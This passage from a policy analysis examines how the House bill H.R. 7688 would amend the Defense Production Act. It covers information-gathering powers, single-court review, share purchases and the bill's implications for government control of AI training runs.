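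Another change would favor the government by letting agencies "waive or revise relevant regulations" to speed up the procurement of critical technologies through priorities and allocations. The bill uses the foreign investment law's definition of these technologies, which is based largely on export controls. Advanced AI chips would probably qualify, but a model's weights might not. Where the clause applied, Commerce could try to waive the rule that gives a company 15 working days to answer an order, or the exception for products the company does not sell. The clause would not help officials who only wanted to stop a training run, because they would not be procuring anything.

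The maximum fine for disobeying a Title I order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. This would change very little in practice, because the general sentencing law already allows fines at least that large.

### How it would change a reporting duty

Section 705 now lets the president collect information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion" to administer or enforce the Act. The bill would cut this to "necessary". For studies of the industrial base, the information would have to be "essential" to the study. Without the reference to the president's discretion, a company could more easily persuade a judge to examine whether a request for information met the test.

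If Congress had passed this text before 2023, some parts of Biden's order would have been easier to attack than others. The location and size of a computing cluster are plainly essential to a study of computing capacity, and the government could make nearly as good a case for asking about planned training runs. It would find it very hard to show that the catch-all question Commerce proposed in 2024 was essential to any specific purpose.

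It is less certain whether officials could demand test results on biological weapons. The bill would narrow section 705, but it would also add "public health emergency preparedness and response activities" to the definition of national defense. Officials could then say that they needed the results to prepare for an engineered epidemic, without showing a link to military supply or critical infrastructure. They would still have to explain why a study of industrial capability required the results. A drafter who wanted these reports could avoid the argument by explicitly adding tests of dangerous capabilities to section 705.

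The bill would also bar officials from using section 705 to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information whose disclosure could substantially harm or embarrass someone. This would not affect reports about chips or training runs, but it could matter if officials demanded users' chatbot logs to find out who had been asking about pathogens, since people tell chatbots a great deal about their health and private lives.

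### One court for every challenge

A clause near the end of the bill would require anyone challenging an action under the Act to sue in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, so a developer could no longer begin before a trial judge in its home state. This change could affect developers more than the emergency condition.

Anthropic's two cases, filed on the same day, suggest how this would delay a first ruling. The trial judge in California ruled after 17 days, while the appeals court in Washington took 30 days to refuse a temporary suspension. If the developer in the February 2027 example had to wait 30 days for a first ruling, its run would have been stopped for almost four weeks of a 60-day order. Appeals courts can act faster in an emergency. But they usually work from the agency's written record and do not hear witnesses, so a developer that suspected officials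 of hiding their real motive would find it harder to prove.

One court would decide what "allocate" means, so Commerce would not face conflicting rulings from different judges. But the clause covers only a "civil action challenging an action", so if the government sued a developer in another court for disobeying an order, the developer could apparently still argue that the order was unlawful. A claim for compensation might also fall outside the clause, since an owner who asks for payment is not necessarily disputing the order.

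The bill would restore one protection by requiring regulations under the Act, which are now exempt, to follow the ordinary federal procedure for notice and public comment. A general rule on training runs would have to go through that procedure unless officials showed good cause to skip it, but an order to a single company would not. The bill would also make voluntary agreements easier to start by deleting the ten-day minimum for consulting antitrust officials and much of the required procedure for drafting an agreement.

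### What the bill does about AI and public money

H.R. 7688 mentions artificial intelligence only once, in a provision that would create a subcommittee on emerging technology within the Defense Production Act Committee, the group of agencies that coordinates use of the Act. The subcommittee would study how certain technologies affect national defense, and would have to consider including AI and semiconductors among them. It would report once a year and could not give orders.

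A rule on software could still lead the government to buy models that AI developers already sell rather than ones made to the Pentagon's specifications. Agencies that spend money appropriated under the Act would have to choose commercial, off-the-shelf software unless none was available, practicable or more cost-effective. The rule would not apply to a rated order paid for from the ordinary defense budget.

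The bill would also regulate government purchases of shares, which the Act does not expressly mention. In July 2025 the Pentagon used section 303 to buy $400 million of stock in MP Materials, a rare earths company, and was in line to become its largest shareholder. Under the bill, the government could not use this power to bring its stake in any company to 15% or more, and it could invest only if the company could not raise private capital on reasonable terms. Leading AI developers raise private capital easily, so the second condition would probably prevent the government from investing in them.

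Other provisions would make large-scale spending easier. Congress would no longer have to authorize purchases above a set threshold, and the DPA Fund could carry over $2 billion from one year to the next instead of $750 million. In return, the president would lose the emergency waiver that both Biden and Trump have used to skip the conditions on Title III spending.

### Who wants which powers

Lawmakers' opinions of the Act have depended heavily on who was using it. In 2020, members of Congress, mostly Democrats, urged Trump to invoke it faster against COVID-19. In 2022, Republicans opposed Biden's use of Title III for clean energy, and in 2023 some Republican officials called his AI reporting requirement an overreach. In October 2026, Trump invoked the Act to increase oil production after determining that energy shortfalls were a risk to national defense (Jeyaretnam 2026, *Trump Invokes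 Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Roll Call described the projects receiving money that month as "GOP-backed".

Libertarian groups have been more consistent. The National Taxpayers Union attacked Biden's order on AI, and the Cato Institute has criticized presidents of both parties. Cato's *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow 2026) calls the law "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" and blames an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". H.R. 7688 would expand that definition again.

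The best argument for keeping the powers broad is that Congress cannot predict the next emergency, as the pandemic showed. But the same breadth let Hegseth threaten Anthropic without saying which power he meant to use. The bill would not have prevented that threat, because an order for one company's own model does not control the general distribution of anything.

The unanimous committee vote suggests that both parties prefer a renewed Act to none. Both also have a reason to want limits, because an extension to 2031 would cover the last two years of Trump's term and more than two and a half years of the next president's, and neither party knows who that will be. At least one provision of the bill suggests distrust of the White House. It would deny Title III aid to any company in which the president, the vice president or their close relatives hold 20% or more.

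The Senate has shown less interest, and no senator had introduced a companion bill when the Congressional Research Service reviewed H.R. 7688 in August. The annual defense authorization bill would be a natural place for its provisions, since Congress used that bill for the last long extension in 2018, and Thune's year-end package would include this year's version. If neither H.R. 7688 nor its contents pass before the new Congress begins on January 3, the sponsors will have to start again in a House with a Democratic majority. Another short extension would carry the present text into 2027 without resolving any of the disputes about AI.

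Congress could settle the largest of those disputes by adding one sentence to the Act. The sentence could create a power to "prohibit" the training of models that endanger critical infrastructure, with findings and a time limit, or it could state in section 104, which never expires, that the Act does not authorize stopping work merely because the product is dangerous. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three proposals now before Congress that would expressly let the government block dangerous AI models. This suggests that their sponsors do not want to rely on the Act for that power. If Congress rejected the proposals, a developer could cite the rejection in court, since the Supreme Court in *West Virginia v. EPA* counted it against the government that Congress had repeatedly declined to create a similar program.
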